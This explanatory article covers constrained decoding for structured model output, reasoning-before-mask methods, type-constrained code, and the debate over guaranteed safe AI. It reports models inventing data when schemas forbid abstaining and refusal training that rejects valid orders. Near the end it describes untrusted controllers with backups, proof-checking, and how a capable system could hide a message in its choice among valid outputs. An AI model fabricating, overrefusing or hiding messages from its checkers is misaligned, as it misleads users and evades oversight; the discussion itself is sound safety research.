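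Some rules work better as checks after generation than as part of the schema. Suppose a schema limits meetings to 120 minutes and a model is about to write 180, one digit at a time. The mask allows `1` and `8` but blocks the `0`, so the entry may end up as 18 minutes, which is valid but wrong. If the limit is only in the validator, 180 causes an error and the program can request a new answer.

A second model can check the output too. Goh and Mueller's tool makes five calls to a model that scores the individual fields and the whole output. It combines field scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Scores of 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98 have an ordinary average of 0.54 but a harmonic mean of 0.10. On four datasets, the tool detected wrong outputs better than simpler scoring by a model and better than token probabilities, which worked inconsistently. Goh and Mueller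 work for Cleanlab, which makes the tool.

### Leaving room for "unknown"

A schema can demand information that the input doesn't contain. OpenAI's example schema for meeting notes avoids this by letting a task's due date and owner be null. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extraction from images, instead instructs the model to fill a required field whose value it can't find with `#` or, where the schema has a fixed list of values, the first value on the list. A program can recognise `#` as a gap, but the first value on a list looks like real data.

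*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models do when the input doesn't contain the answer. The test asked how people had reacted to a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but didn't include the text of any reply. When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of 40 trials. It never invented one when the schema allowed "insufficient evidence", and always did when the fields were required and had no such option.

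Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required fields in all 40 trials and explained why in prose. The output was invalid, but the parse error correctly signaled a problem. A plain mask would have blocked the explanation, though some providers let a refusal override the schema.

Fields with a fixed list of values need the extra option most. When Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed, it made up the customer's mood in all 20 cases. In the free-text field for a quotation, it wrote that none was available.

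An option to abstain doesn't help if the model doesn't use it. Usman ran five open models with a mask that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null. In about 200 outputs, they never chose either for the three fields that described the reaction. These models had invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of their prose answers, so the format was not the main cause. Usman gave GPT-5.5 and the Claude models the schema only in the prompt, so the study doesn't show how they behave under a mask.

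Training a model to refuse can also make it refuse valid requests. Ahmed and colleagues taught their models to refuse anything that wasn't purely an order. Depending on the format, Qwen3.5-0.8B refused 96% to 99% of the unseen inputs it should have refused, but also 2% to 5% of real orders. When the format was plain words, it refused 6.1% of orders that included a greeting, "please" or thanks, compared with 2.6% of other orders.

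### Comparing with a free-text answer

If the model also answers in free text, a program can compare that answer with the structured one. The two can differ even when the model reasons freely before filling in a constrained field. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) reports that on some school mathematics problems, constrained decoding failed to put the answer from the reasoning into the answer field.

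A second run without a mask serves the same purpose. In Ray's calendar test, the model got 183 entries right without a mask and 96 with one. At least 87 of the 104 entries it got wrong with the mask were therefore right without it, and comparing the two outputs would have flagged them. This check requires a second call for every request, and it misses any mistake that the model makes both times.

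## How can a format be guaranteed without losing accuracy?

Most remedies let the model work out its answer before the mask limits what it can write. Training also helps by making the model less likely to write anything the mask would block.

### A reasoning field before the answer

Suppose a warehouse receives emails such as "Order 7143: three crates of twelve bottles, two broken on arrival" and needs the number of usable bottles. The simplest remedy is to add a text field for the reasoning to the schema, ahead of the answer field:

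```
{"reasoning": "3 crates of 12 make 36. Two broke, so 34 are left.", "bottles": 34}
```

The model writes its reasoning first, so it can use that reasoning when it writes the numeric answer. One call is enough, the format guarantee covers the whole output, and the only overhead is the reasoning tokens. The decoder has to enforce the order of the fields, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's worst results in JSON mode came from answering before reasoning.

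A reasoning field doesn't remove all of the accuracy loss caused by requiring a format. The formats that Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested had room for reasoning before the answer, and the six open models still lost almost 6 points on average under grammar-constrained decoding.

Long reasoning can also use up the token limit before the model reaches the answer field. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Qwen3.5-9B solved 85.7% of the GSM8K problems when it reasoned inside enforced JSON, and 93.4% when it reasoned freely and the constraint applied only to the answer. But 8% of the outputs with a reasoning field didn't parse, which the paper links to the token limit. About 93% of the outputs that parsed were right, so parsing failures account for nearly all of the difference.

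Sometimes the field improves the reasoning. In free text, Nemotron-3-Nano often started filling in a table for a logic puzzle before it had worked through the clues. Lee and colleagues found that JSON made it reason first, and its accuracy on these puzzles rose by 6.5 points with the mask on.

### A second call that changes the format

The model can also answer in free text and convert the answer afterwards:

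1. The program sends the problem without mentioning a format, and the model answers freely.
2. The program sends the problem and that answer back with a description of the format. The model rewrites the answer, with the mask on if the developer needs a guarantee.

Lee and colleagues compared this with a single formatted answer across 72 combinations of six open models, three tasks and four formats. The second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 and worsened it in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points.

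Some models did better than in free text. On the GPQA science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 5 points below its free-text score with one call and 7 points above it with two. The second call must have changed some answers or made them easier for the scoring program to find, because restating an answer can't make it more accurate.

Rewriting can also sharply reduce accuracy. When Qwen3-8B had to convert its logic-puzzle answers into LaTeX, and the prompt showed the grammar but no examples, it scored 27 points below free text if the mask was applied and 36 points below if it wasn't. When the prompt contained examples instead of the grammar, it scored almost 5 points above free text.

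For writing tasks, the second call recovered part of the lost quality. It reduced the loss caused by asking for LaTeX from 6.8 to 0.5 points for Qwen3-32B and from 13.7 to 6.1 points for Qwen3-8B.

The method takes longer and, according to Lee and colleagues, uses roughly twice as many tokens. Without a mask, the second call can also break the format. *Thinking Before Constraining* reports that, on the task with 49 possible diagnoses, the second model sometimes put a phrase before the diagnosis, which made correct answers harder to read. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy was 22.9% with that method and 50.1% when a mask constrained the answer after free reasoning.

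Nguyen and colleagues measured the mask's effect by keeping the prompt and the reasoning the same. On Last Letter, adding a mask to the second call raised the accuracy of all six Qwen models they tested by 2.8 to 5.8 points. That mask also excluded impossible answers, so the gain doesn't come from format enforcement alone.

### Hidden thinking before a constrained answer

Many recent models can write a separate thinking passage before the visible answer. The decoder leaves this passage unconstrained and turns the mask on when the answer begins. This takes only one call, but the thinking can be long. Lee and colleagues compared formatted answers with and without thinking in the same 72 combinations of model, task and format:

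| Result | Second call | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 42 | 43 |
| Significantly worse | 2 | 11 |
| No significant change | 28 | 18 |
| Average change in accuracy | +6.8 points | +9.2 points |

Part of the gain from thinking is unrelated to format, since Qwen3-32B's free-text score on MATH-500 also rose, from 84.4% to 93.7%, when it was allowed to think. A better measure of the format tax compares formatted and free-text answers that both follow thinking. By that measure, the six models' formatted answers on MATH-500 averaged between 3 points below free text and 1 point above it, compared with 5 to 10 points below without thinking.

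Asking for a format seems to have little effect on the models' thinking. They thought for about as long whether or not they had to format the answer (the correlation was 0.72), and at most 3% of the sentences in their thinking contained words related to formatting.

Eight of the 11 significant losses were on logic puzzles. The two OLMo models also did worse on these puzzles in free text when they were thinking. OLMo-3-7B, for example, dropped from 69.3% to 51.7%. So thinking itself probably caused most of these losses, perhaps because it ran into the 8,192-token limit.

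Thinking didn't help with writing. Qwen3-32B lost 8.4 points in LaTeX with thinking, compared with 6.8 without.

### Switching the mask on at a trigger

A developer who controls the decoder can get unconstrained reasoning and a constrained answer in one output, even from a model with no thinking mode. The decoder applies the mask only after the model generates a particular piece of text, called the trigger.

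CRANE, which Banerjee and colleagues published in February 2025, uses a pair of markers, such as `<<` and `>>`:

1. Instructions and examples in the prompt encourage the model to put formulas between the markers.
2. The decoder samples without a mask until `<<` appears.
3. It then applies a mask for the grammar `<<` formula `>>`.
4. After `>>`, it removes the mask and waits for the next `<<`.

Banerjee and colleagues tested CRANE on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems that have variables in place of numbers and formulas as answers. The table gives averages over the nine models they tested, all from 2024 and early 2025.

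| Method | Correct | Valid formula | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula only, with mask | 28.3% | 96.2% | 26 |
| Free reasoning, no mask | 31.6% | 88.9% | 185 |
| CRANE | 36.7% | 93.7% | 196 |

CRANE was the most accurate but did not guarantee a valid formula. The mask has no effect if the model never writes `<<`, and the model can reach the token limit before it writes `>>`.

Three models also translated arguments into formal logic. The ordinary mask already allowed reasoning in comments on this task, but CRANE was still 3 to 7 points more accurate. Between 12% and 24% of CRANE's translations did not compile.

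*Thinking Before Constraining* introduced a method called In-Writing in January 2026. When the model generates the end token, the decoder discards it and turns on the mask, and the model then adds its answer in JSON. The model doesn't have to learn special markers because it already uses the end token to finish an answer.

In tests of six Qwen models on three reasoning tasks, every In-Writing output parsed, and the JSON typically added 5 to 20 tokens. However, the published algorithm starts the JSON only after the model finishes its reasoning and generates the end token, so a model that reaches the token limit first produces no JSON. A developer could prevent this by turning the mask on at the limit and reserving enough tokens for the answer.

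A badly chosen trigger can interrupt the reasoning. For example, one version of In-Writing also turned the mask on whenever the model wrote `{`. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | `{` or end token | End token only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.9% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.8% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.9% | 77.9% |

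Mathematical notation can contain a brace in the middle of a solution. The brace triggers the mask, which forces the model to give its final answer before it has found one. An early trigger should do less harm in CRANE, because the decoder returns to free text after `>>`, whereas In-Writing stops after the first JSON object.

On eight of the models that Banerjee and colleagues used for GSM-Symbolic, In-Writing averaged 54% and CRANE 36%. But an automatic checker scored CRANE's outputs, while the In-Writing team graded its own by hand and ignored differences between similar operations, such as two ways of rounding. It isn't clear how much of the gap would remain with the same scoring.

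Even after the model has reasoned freely, the mask can corrupt the answer when the model copies it into the required format. In one example, the reasoning ended with "$52,500" but the answer field contained "52". The schema probably allowed digits but no commas, so the model closed the field where it would have written the comma. (The right answer was 25,000, so the output would have been wrong anyway.) Allowing commas in the schema and removing them afterwards with a line of code would avoid this error.

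### Drafting first

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) proposes draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes an unconstrained draft. The program then adds the draft to the prompt and generates the final output with the mask on. This is essentially the second-call method, but the paper also gives a mathematical account of why it should work.

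They start from Zₜ, the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at step t. The smaller it is, the more the mask changes the model's distribution. They measure the change at one step as log(1/Zₜ) and add it up over the output:

projection tax = average of Σ log(1/Zₜ) over the masked outputs

In the earlier example where the model would most likely have begun with `Sure`, the allowed tokens had a total probability of 0.36, which adds log(1/0.36) ≈ 1.02 to the tax. If a draft raised that probability to 0.9, the step would add only 0.11.

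They illustrate this with the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81 and a schema that has a single answer field. The model answered 27 under the mask alone. With a draft, it gave the correct answer, 14, with a probability close to 1.

But a high projection tax doesn't necessarily make an answer worse. Every valid output in this example starts with the same forced characters, so the mask raises the probability of all of them by the same factor and leaves the odds between 14 and 27 unchanged. The draft more likely helps because it lets the model reason before answering, which the schema doesn't. The wrong answer, 27, supports this because it is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate result on the way to 14.

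Drafting raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 32.9% to 43.5%, averaged over six models and four datasets. On GSM8K, the share rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 49.4% to 73.9% for one with 1.5 billion.

Drafting requires a second generation, but a smaller model can do it because the draft already contains most of the reasoning. The program can also generate several drafts and choose the best.

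### What training adds to a mask

Training can shift probability onto valid outputs, so the mask changes less. Masking divides a valid output's probability by the product of Zₜ over its steps. If Zₜ is 0.99 at each of 100 steps, the output's probability is multiplied by 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. If training raises Zₜ to 0.9999, the factor is only 1.01. The model then behaves almost as it would without a mask, while the mask still blocks the rare errors that training can't rule out. OpenAI combined training and masking in this way for Structured Outputs.

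Training might also reduce the accuracy a model loses when it is asked for a format, which a mask can't do. The training probably has to suit the format, though, as gpt-5.4-nano's collapse under an XML mask suggests.

GrammarRL, the September 2026 method mentioned earlier, trains a model specifically to work under a mask. Each round of training has four steps:

1. For each input, the model samples three outputs with the mask on. Beam search, which follows several of the most probable partial outputs at once, adds a fourth.
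2. A frozen copy of the original model gives each output two scores. The direct score is the average log-probability of the output's tokens given the input. The reverse score is the average log-probability of the input's tokens given the output.
3. The training program adds the two scores with equal weight, after putting them on the same scale, and compares each output's total with the average of the other three.
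4. It makes the better outputs more probable and the worse ones less so, with a penalty for moving too far from the frozen copy.

The frozen copy scores the outputs without the mask, because a mask can give a high probability to an output to which the model assigns a very low probability without it, as with `ac` in the earlier example. The reverse score penalizes vague outputs, which may be probable but lose information from the input.

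Tuccio and colleagues tested three tasks: translating English into American Sign Language glosses (written labels for signs), classifying scientific abstracts, and extracting names from news text. The table gives scores out of 100, all with the mask on. Scores are comparable only within a task because they measure different things.

| Task | Llama model | Greedy | Beam search | GrammarRL, greedy |
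|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses | 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Glosses | 3B | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| Glosses | 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Classification | 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Classification | 3B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Classification | 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names | 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Names | 3B | 68.1 | 81.9 | 81.2 |
| Names | 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

GrammarRL improved on greedy decoding in all nine cases. Beam search with the untrained model did even better at extracting names, but it generates about three times as much text per request.

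Neither score was reliable alone. With only the reverse score, the 8B model's result on names fell from 75.2 to 59.7.

With the 1B model, Tuccio and colleagues also tried methods that draw ten samples per request and select or reweight them. The best sampling method scored 34.6 on glosses, far below GrammarRL's 55.4 on the same test data. On names, the best sampling method matched GrammarRL, and on classification it scored 44.2 to GrammarRL's 40.0.

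All the reported scores come from runs with the mask on, so they don't show how often the trained models would produce valid output without it. Tuccio and colleagues trained each model once per setting. A developer who changes the grammar has to train the model again. The tasks need little step-by-step reasoning, so the results don't show whether this training would reduce the format tax in mathematics.

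### One extraction task, three set-ups

The warehouse could process its emails with trained format following plus validate and retry, with a mask alone, or with free reasoning followed by a masked answer. The following comparison uses invented but plausible numbers:

- Each request contains 400 tokens, the JSON answer has 20 and free reasoning has 100.
- Without a mask, 93% of attempts are valid. The program makes up to three attempts, which fail independently.
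- Without reasoning, 80% of the answers that would be valid even without a mask are right. Of the answers that only the mask makes valid, half are right.
- With reasoning, 90% of the answers are right, with or without a mask.
- The tool enforces the schema exactly, and every output finishes.

| Set-up | Valid | Right | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, validate and retry | 99.97% | 80% | 1.07 | 430 | 21 |
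| Mask alone | 100% | 78% | 1 | 400 | 20 |
| Free reasoning, then mask at a trigger | 100% | 90% | 1 | 400 | 120 |
| Free reasoning, then a masked second call | 100% | 90% | 2 | 900 | 120 |

Of the 1,000 emails, 930 would have produced valid output even without the mask, and 744 of those answers are right. With the mask alone, the other 70 add 35 right answers, for a total of 779. With retries, the program would have replaced those 70 outputs with new attempts, and about 56 of the new answers would have been right, for a total of about 800.

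The 10-point gain in the last two rows comes from reasoning, not from the mask. Under these assumptions, a model that reasons first and then writes JSON without the mask would also be right 90% of the time, and would write about 129 tokens per email.

Validate and retry is reasonable when the model rarely breaks the format, a failed request does little harm, or the schema has rules that the constrained-decoding tool can't enforce. It works much less well when the model often breaks the format. At a validity rate of 55.7%, the average for the open models in *The Format Tax*, the program would make an average of 1.64 calls per email and would still have no valid output for 9% of them.

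The mask alone suits copying and classification tasks that need little reasoning, such as finding the order number. Lee and colleagues expect the format tax to be smaller for simple extraction, but they didn't test this. Using only the mask is also the cheapest option, which matters for a service with millions of short requests.

Counting the usable bottles requires arithmetic, so the extra 100 tokens are probably worth using. A developer who runs an open model can use the end token as a trigger. One who uses a commercial service can turn on thinking if the provider combines it with an enforced schema. If the model has no thinking mode, or the task is mainly writing, the second call is the better choice.

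## Which other properties could be guaranteed in the same way?

The format guarantee holds because the mask blocks every token that would leave the text with no valid completion. This reasoning isn't specific to JSON, and it suggests four conditions under which a decoder, or another program that controls what a model can do, could guarantee some other property. These conditions come from analyzing the format case and are not an established theorem.

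1. The property has an exact definition, so a program can decide whether any finished output has it.
2. A program can also check unfinished output and tell whether it can still become an output with the property.
3. At every step, at least one allowed continuation exists.
4. All output passes through the check before it has any effect.

If the check on unfinished output is exact, an allowed continuation always exists, unless the vocabulary lacks the tokens for it. But many real checks are approximate. If nothing uses the output until it is complete, a validator at the end can replace the second and third conditions, though it may reject every attempt.

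| Property | Exact definition | Check on unfinished output | What a guarantee leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON that fits a schema | Yes | Yes | Whether the values are right |
| Code that type-checks | Yes | For part of the language | Whether the code does its job |
| No banned words | Yes | Yes | The same meaning in other words |
| Only permitted tool calls | Yes | Yes, call by call | Whether a call is wise |
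| A program that never does a certain thing | Often | Usually only for a finished program with a proof | Whether the thing it rules out is the one that matters |
| Truthful or harmless text | No | No | – |

### Code that type-checks

Before a program runs, a compiler usually checks that it follows the rules of its language. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, these rules include types, so a function that takes text won't accept a number. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that only about 6% of the compilation errors in TypeScript code from six open-weight models were syntax errors. The other 94% were violations of typing rules, which a context-free grammar can't express in general.

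An ordinary type checker meets the first condition but not the second, because it checks only finished programs. Suppose a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` expects text. Closing the bracket now would cause an error, but the model can still avoid it by adding `.toString()`, which turns a number into text. Mündler and colleagues' engine detects such possibilities by recording the type of every name the program has declared, then searching for a chain of operations that leads from the expression's current type to the required one.

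This search is too slow to run on the whole vocabulary. When Mündler and colleagues computed full masks, every test task exceeded the five-minute limit. Their engine instead samples a token, checks only that token, and samples again if the check fails. This gives the same probabilities as a mask, and the first token passed in 99.4% of cases. The median time per program still rose by 39% on one benchmark and 52% on the other.

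The table shows the total number of programs that failed to compile when the six models wrote code from a description. The middle column is calculated as if a syntax mask repaired every syntax error.

| Benchmark | Programs | No constraint | Syntax enforced | Types enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 3,816 | 292 | 259 | 94 |
| MBPP | 2,304 | 248 | 233 | 117 |

The average reduction per model was 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% on average in relative terms. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. The gain averaged 37% when the models had to repair code that didn't compile.

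Errors remained because, after the engine blocked a token, some models kept adding operations in a loop until they ran out of time or tokens.

### When the checker rejects good programs

The engine supports only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues used it as a fallback. They first generated each program without constraints, and if it didn't compile, they generated a new one with types enforced. The unconstrained runs had no second attempt, so part of the gain may come from trying again.

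*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested the same engine on the same six models but applied it to every program, and the results reversed. The table shows HumanEval results at the lowest temperature, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Passes tests, free | Passes tests, types enforced | Compiles, free | Compiles, types enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
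| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 67.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8% | 68.0% | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |

Enforcing types made four of the six models less likely to produce a program that compiled, mainly because more programs ran out of time or tokens.

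Biagiola and colleagues trace the loss to valid programs that the engine rejects. Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled without constraints, and the engine would have blocked 982 of them. In one task, the model began to call `isPalindrome` before defining it. TypeScript allows this if the definition comes later in the file, but the engine doesn't. After `is`, the engine allowed only the names of existing functions, so the model wrote `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

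Nguyen and colleagues' proof that masking never makes a correct answer less likely assumes that the constraint allows the correct answer, so it doesn't apply here. An engine could in principle accept a call to an undefined function and then block the end of the program until the definition appears, just as a JSON mask blocks the end of the output until the closing brace appears. It would also have to make sure the definition fits every earlier call.

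To test their explanation, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a configuration file format simple enough for an engine to support completely. With complete support, constrained decoding beat free generation by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. When they removed features from the engine, performance dropped by as much as 97%.

Training can also narrow the gap between a model's scores with and without type enforcement. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded two models for writing programs that the TypeScript engine accepts. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-32B's score with types enforced rose by 5.3 points, to about 77%, but it still scored about 82% without enforcement. Gemma 2 2B scored about 32% with or without enforcement, partly because its score without enforcement had fallen by 3.7 points. Some of the test tasks were also used in training, so the gains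 may be smaller on new tasks. Until an engine supports nearly everything a model tends to write, it is safer to compile the unconstrained output first and enforce types only if that fails.

### Banned words

A ban on a word meets all four conditions. To ban the letters `cat`, an engine only needs to track whether the text so far ends in `c`, in `ca` or in neither. It checks each candidate token letter by letter from that state, so it also catches a word split across two tokens. The model can always write some other letter, so the ban never leaves it without a valid continuation.

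Constrained decoding can enforce a ban on the string `cat` exactly, but spelling is a poor guide to what people want to ban. The same ban blocks "education", which contains the string. If the developer bans only the whole word, the model can still write `cat`, but the mask must then block a space, a full stop and the end token. The model then has to continue with a longer word such as "cats" or "catalogue", even where the context calls for "cat".

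A model can also express a meaning without using the banned words. In the film-review experiment described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues blocked the two words the prompt asked for, "Positive" and "Negative", and allowed ten others with similar meanings. The models still gave the right verdict 76.0% to 85.8% of the time, and each kept at least 90% of the accuracy it had without a mask.

Nguyen and colleagues consider this promising for content filters, since a model can give its answer without using a prohibited word. But the same result shows that the ban fails if a developer wants to suppress the answer itself. The experiment is preliminary, and its mask supplied the synonyms, so it doesn't show how often a model would evade a ban without that help. In free text, though, a model has far more than ten alternatives, including misspellings, other languages and descriptions that run to whole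 sentences. Banning them all would require an exact definition of the meaning to be suppressed.

### Permitted tool calls

An office assistant might have a tool for sending email, with a schema that limits the recipient to five colleagues and attachments to one folder. Constrained decoding then guarantees that every completed call names one of the five and attaches only files from that folder. It can't guarantee that the recipient should see those files, so a call that satisfies the schema could still send the salary list to the wrong person.

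The program that carries out tool calls is a better place to check them than the decoder, because it receives every call, whichever model wrote it, and can inspect the complete call before executing it. But the limit holds only if the model has no other way to take the same action. A second tool that runs arbitrary commands could send an email to anyone, even if the email tool's schema restricts recipients.

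A sequence of permitted calls can also do something the developer never meant to permit, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing its contents. A program can prevent this by recording past calls and blocking all email once the assistant has opened a confidential file. The sequence of calls so far corresponds to the unfinished output, and the program has to check it at every step because it can't take back an email. The rule is exact, but it also blocks emails unrelated to the file. Blocking only the emails that reveal the file's contents would again require a definition of meaning.

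Effects on other people's systems are even harder to define, as one reader pointed out in the comments on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. But if a series of ordinary requests could trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet, somebody would have to describe the bug before anyone could prove that a program never sends such a series.

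### Program behaviour and Rice's theorem

A developer may also want a guarantee about what a program written by a model will do when it runs. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits such guarantees. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

The proof uses the halting problem. Take the property of printing 42:

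1. Assume that a checker can always tell whether a program prints 42.
2. Take any program P, and build a new program that runs P to the end, discards P's output and then prints 42.
3. The new program prints 42 if and only if P eventually stops.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

The theorem rules out only a checker that always gives an answer, accepts every safe program and rejects every unsafe one. A checker can still classify a great many programs correctly. The theorem doesn't affect formats, because whether a text is valid JSON depends only on the text and not on what happens when a computer runs it.

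Rice's theorem rules out a universal method for verifying AI safety, as the online essay *The Verification Gap* argues, but developers can do without one. In a reply to Dickson, Steve Omohundro, who proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, wrote that nobody needs to verify software in general, because engineers can design systems that can be verified. An untrusted AI system would write a program and a proof that the program is safe. A simple, trusted program would check the proof and run the AI's program only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is a mechanical task that always ends, even if finding the proof was very hard.

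This arrangement avoids the theorem by rejecting some safe programs. Suppose a program must never write outside a list with 100 places. A program that writes only to the fifth place is easy to prove safe. Another program searches for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture and writes outside the list only if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, that program is safe too, but the checker will reject it until somebody supplies a proof. Few useful programs are like this one, but the TypeScript results show that rejecting good programs can be a serious drawback when a model often writes the kind that the checker rejects.

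### Truthfulness and harmlessness

To guarantee truthful text, a program would have to decide whether any given sentence is true. One can define truthfulness strictly in theory. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an artificial general intelligence if it always matches or exceeds human capability. They prove that no system can meet all three definitions.

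The result depends on how strict the definitions are. A system that declines every question never makes a false claim, so safety in this sense is easy to achieve alone. The conflict comes from adding the other requirements, and a system that usually but not always matches people might avoid it. Even with this definition of safety, a decoder would still need a way to identify false claims.

A narrower property can often be enforced. Suppose a model has to support each claim with a quotation from a given document. The mask can allow a token inside the quotation marks only if the quotation so far, including that token, appears word for word in the document. This meets all four conditions and makes an invented quotation impossible, but it doesn't guarantee that the quotation supports the claim.

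Harmlessness is harder to guarantee because the same text can be harmless in one situation and harmful in another. A check that reads only the output cannot determine whether "Take two tablets" is good or dangerous advice for a particular patient.

A developer could use the score of a classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful text, as a stand-in for harm and discard every output that scores above 0.5. A program can enforce this exact rule, but it guarantees only a low score, so harmful text that the classifier scores at 0.5 or below will still pass. Applying the rule token by token would be harder, because a sentence that seems harmful at first may turn out to be a warning.

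### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose guarantees about the effects of AI systems on the world. They argue that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe. They consider testing insufficient because nobody can test every input and situation in which people will use the system.

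The design has three parts. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A world model describes the effects a given output would have. A verifier then checks that, according to the world model, the output meets the specification. The guarantee can be a limit on a probability, for example that a component has at most a 1% chance of getting hotter than 15°C.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal by one of its co-authors, describes a close counterpart to the mask. An advanced controller that nobody fully trusts runs the system while a simple backup controller stands by. A program checks at each step that the backup could still bring the system back to safety.

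Suppose a tank must stay below 50°C, the backup controller can keep it below that limit from any temperature up to 48°C, and the advanced controller can raise it by at most 2°C per step. The program looks two steps ahead. At 44°C, the tank can reach at most 48°C, so the advanced controller stays in charge. At 45°C, it could reach 49°C, so the backup takes over. The tank must stay at temperatures the backup can handle, just as the text in the format proof must stay completable. As in that proof, the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the advanced controller performs.

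Critics doubt that anyone can build the specification and the world model. Dickson argues that a proof covers only a simplified description of the world. His example is the Mars lander that carried the Perseverance rover. Its engineers verified that the onboard software was free of certain errors, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, made a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said of the problem that "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality.

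Hatfield-Dodds also pointed out that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current tools to verify. This is a strong objection to plans to prove something about the model itself. It is a weaker objection to a design that checks each output, because such a check, like a mask, doesn't need to use the model's parameters.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, it can correctly state that a temperature will stay below 50°C without predicting the exact temperature. A monitor can compare the predictions with what actually happens and switch to the backup if they disagree. The guarantee depends on the world model being right, and the monitor tests whether it is. A commenter objected that a monitor would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, but this overlooks the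 guarantee's dependence on the world model.

The same commenter also dismissed the idea that anyone could build world models that are both cautious and useful. A world model that allows for every outcome is never wrong, but a verifier that relied on it would approve nothing. The two sides mainly disagree about how many fields permit a model that is cautious but still useful.

DNA synthesis is their main test case. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that synthesis machines should make only DNA that carries a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what much of human genetic material does. The defence proposes a cruder test, which compares each protein of a virus with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect people. This test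 would also block some useful gene therapies, and the defence concedes that it is too hard to carry out at present. Even if it worked, it would show only that a virus can't get into human cells, not that a piece of DNA is harmless.

A further objection is that a schema usually allows many valid outputs, and a very capable system could hide a message or a harmful effect in its choice among them. The essay proposes requiring a second proof, that the approved solution is the only one. The system can then either give that solution or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. This would work for a problem with a single right answer, but not for writing an email, which has no unique correct wording.

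Proponents expect AI to make the work much easier. By the time the essay appeared, the best success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but he thinks the earlier steps of modelling and specification are harder. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits. One argument is a proof that even simple forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. Such problems can take impractically long to solve, but a proposed solution is quick to check, so the result alone doesn't rule out Omohundro's arrangement, in which an untrusted system does the searching.

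The two sides agree on more than the titles of their essays suggest. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, and the defence lists secure software, power grids and supply chains among the proposal's most promising uses. Engineers in these fields can write down what they want, and verified software already exists, including seL4, the core of an operating system. The proposal's defender doesn't claim that the approach suits chatbots, because in natural language "formally specifying safety seems intractable". Another reader commented on the same essay to ask how anyone could specify that a system must not exploit human psychology, an ability the essay lists among the dangers the approach should address.

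### Training where no specification exists

Developers can train a model towards a property without defining it. People can often tell which of two answers is more honest or more considerate even when they can't write a rule for it, and a developer can train a model on thousands of these judgements. Some of the judgements can be wrong, as long as they push the model in the right direction on average, whereas a mask enforces any mistake in its definition on every output.

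Hatfield-Dodds's second reason is that he expects conventional software, which engineers can verify, never to match machine learning at the tasks it does best. People will therefore keep using learned systems for those tasks, and someone has to make those systems safer without a proof.

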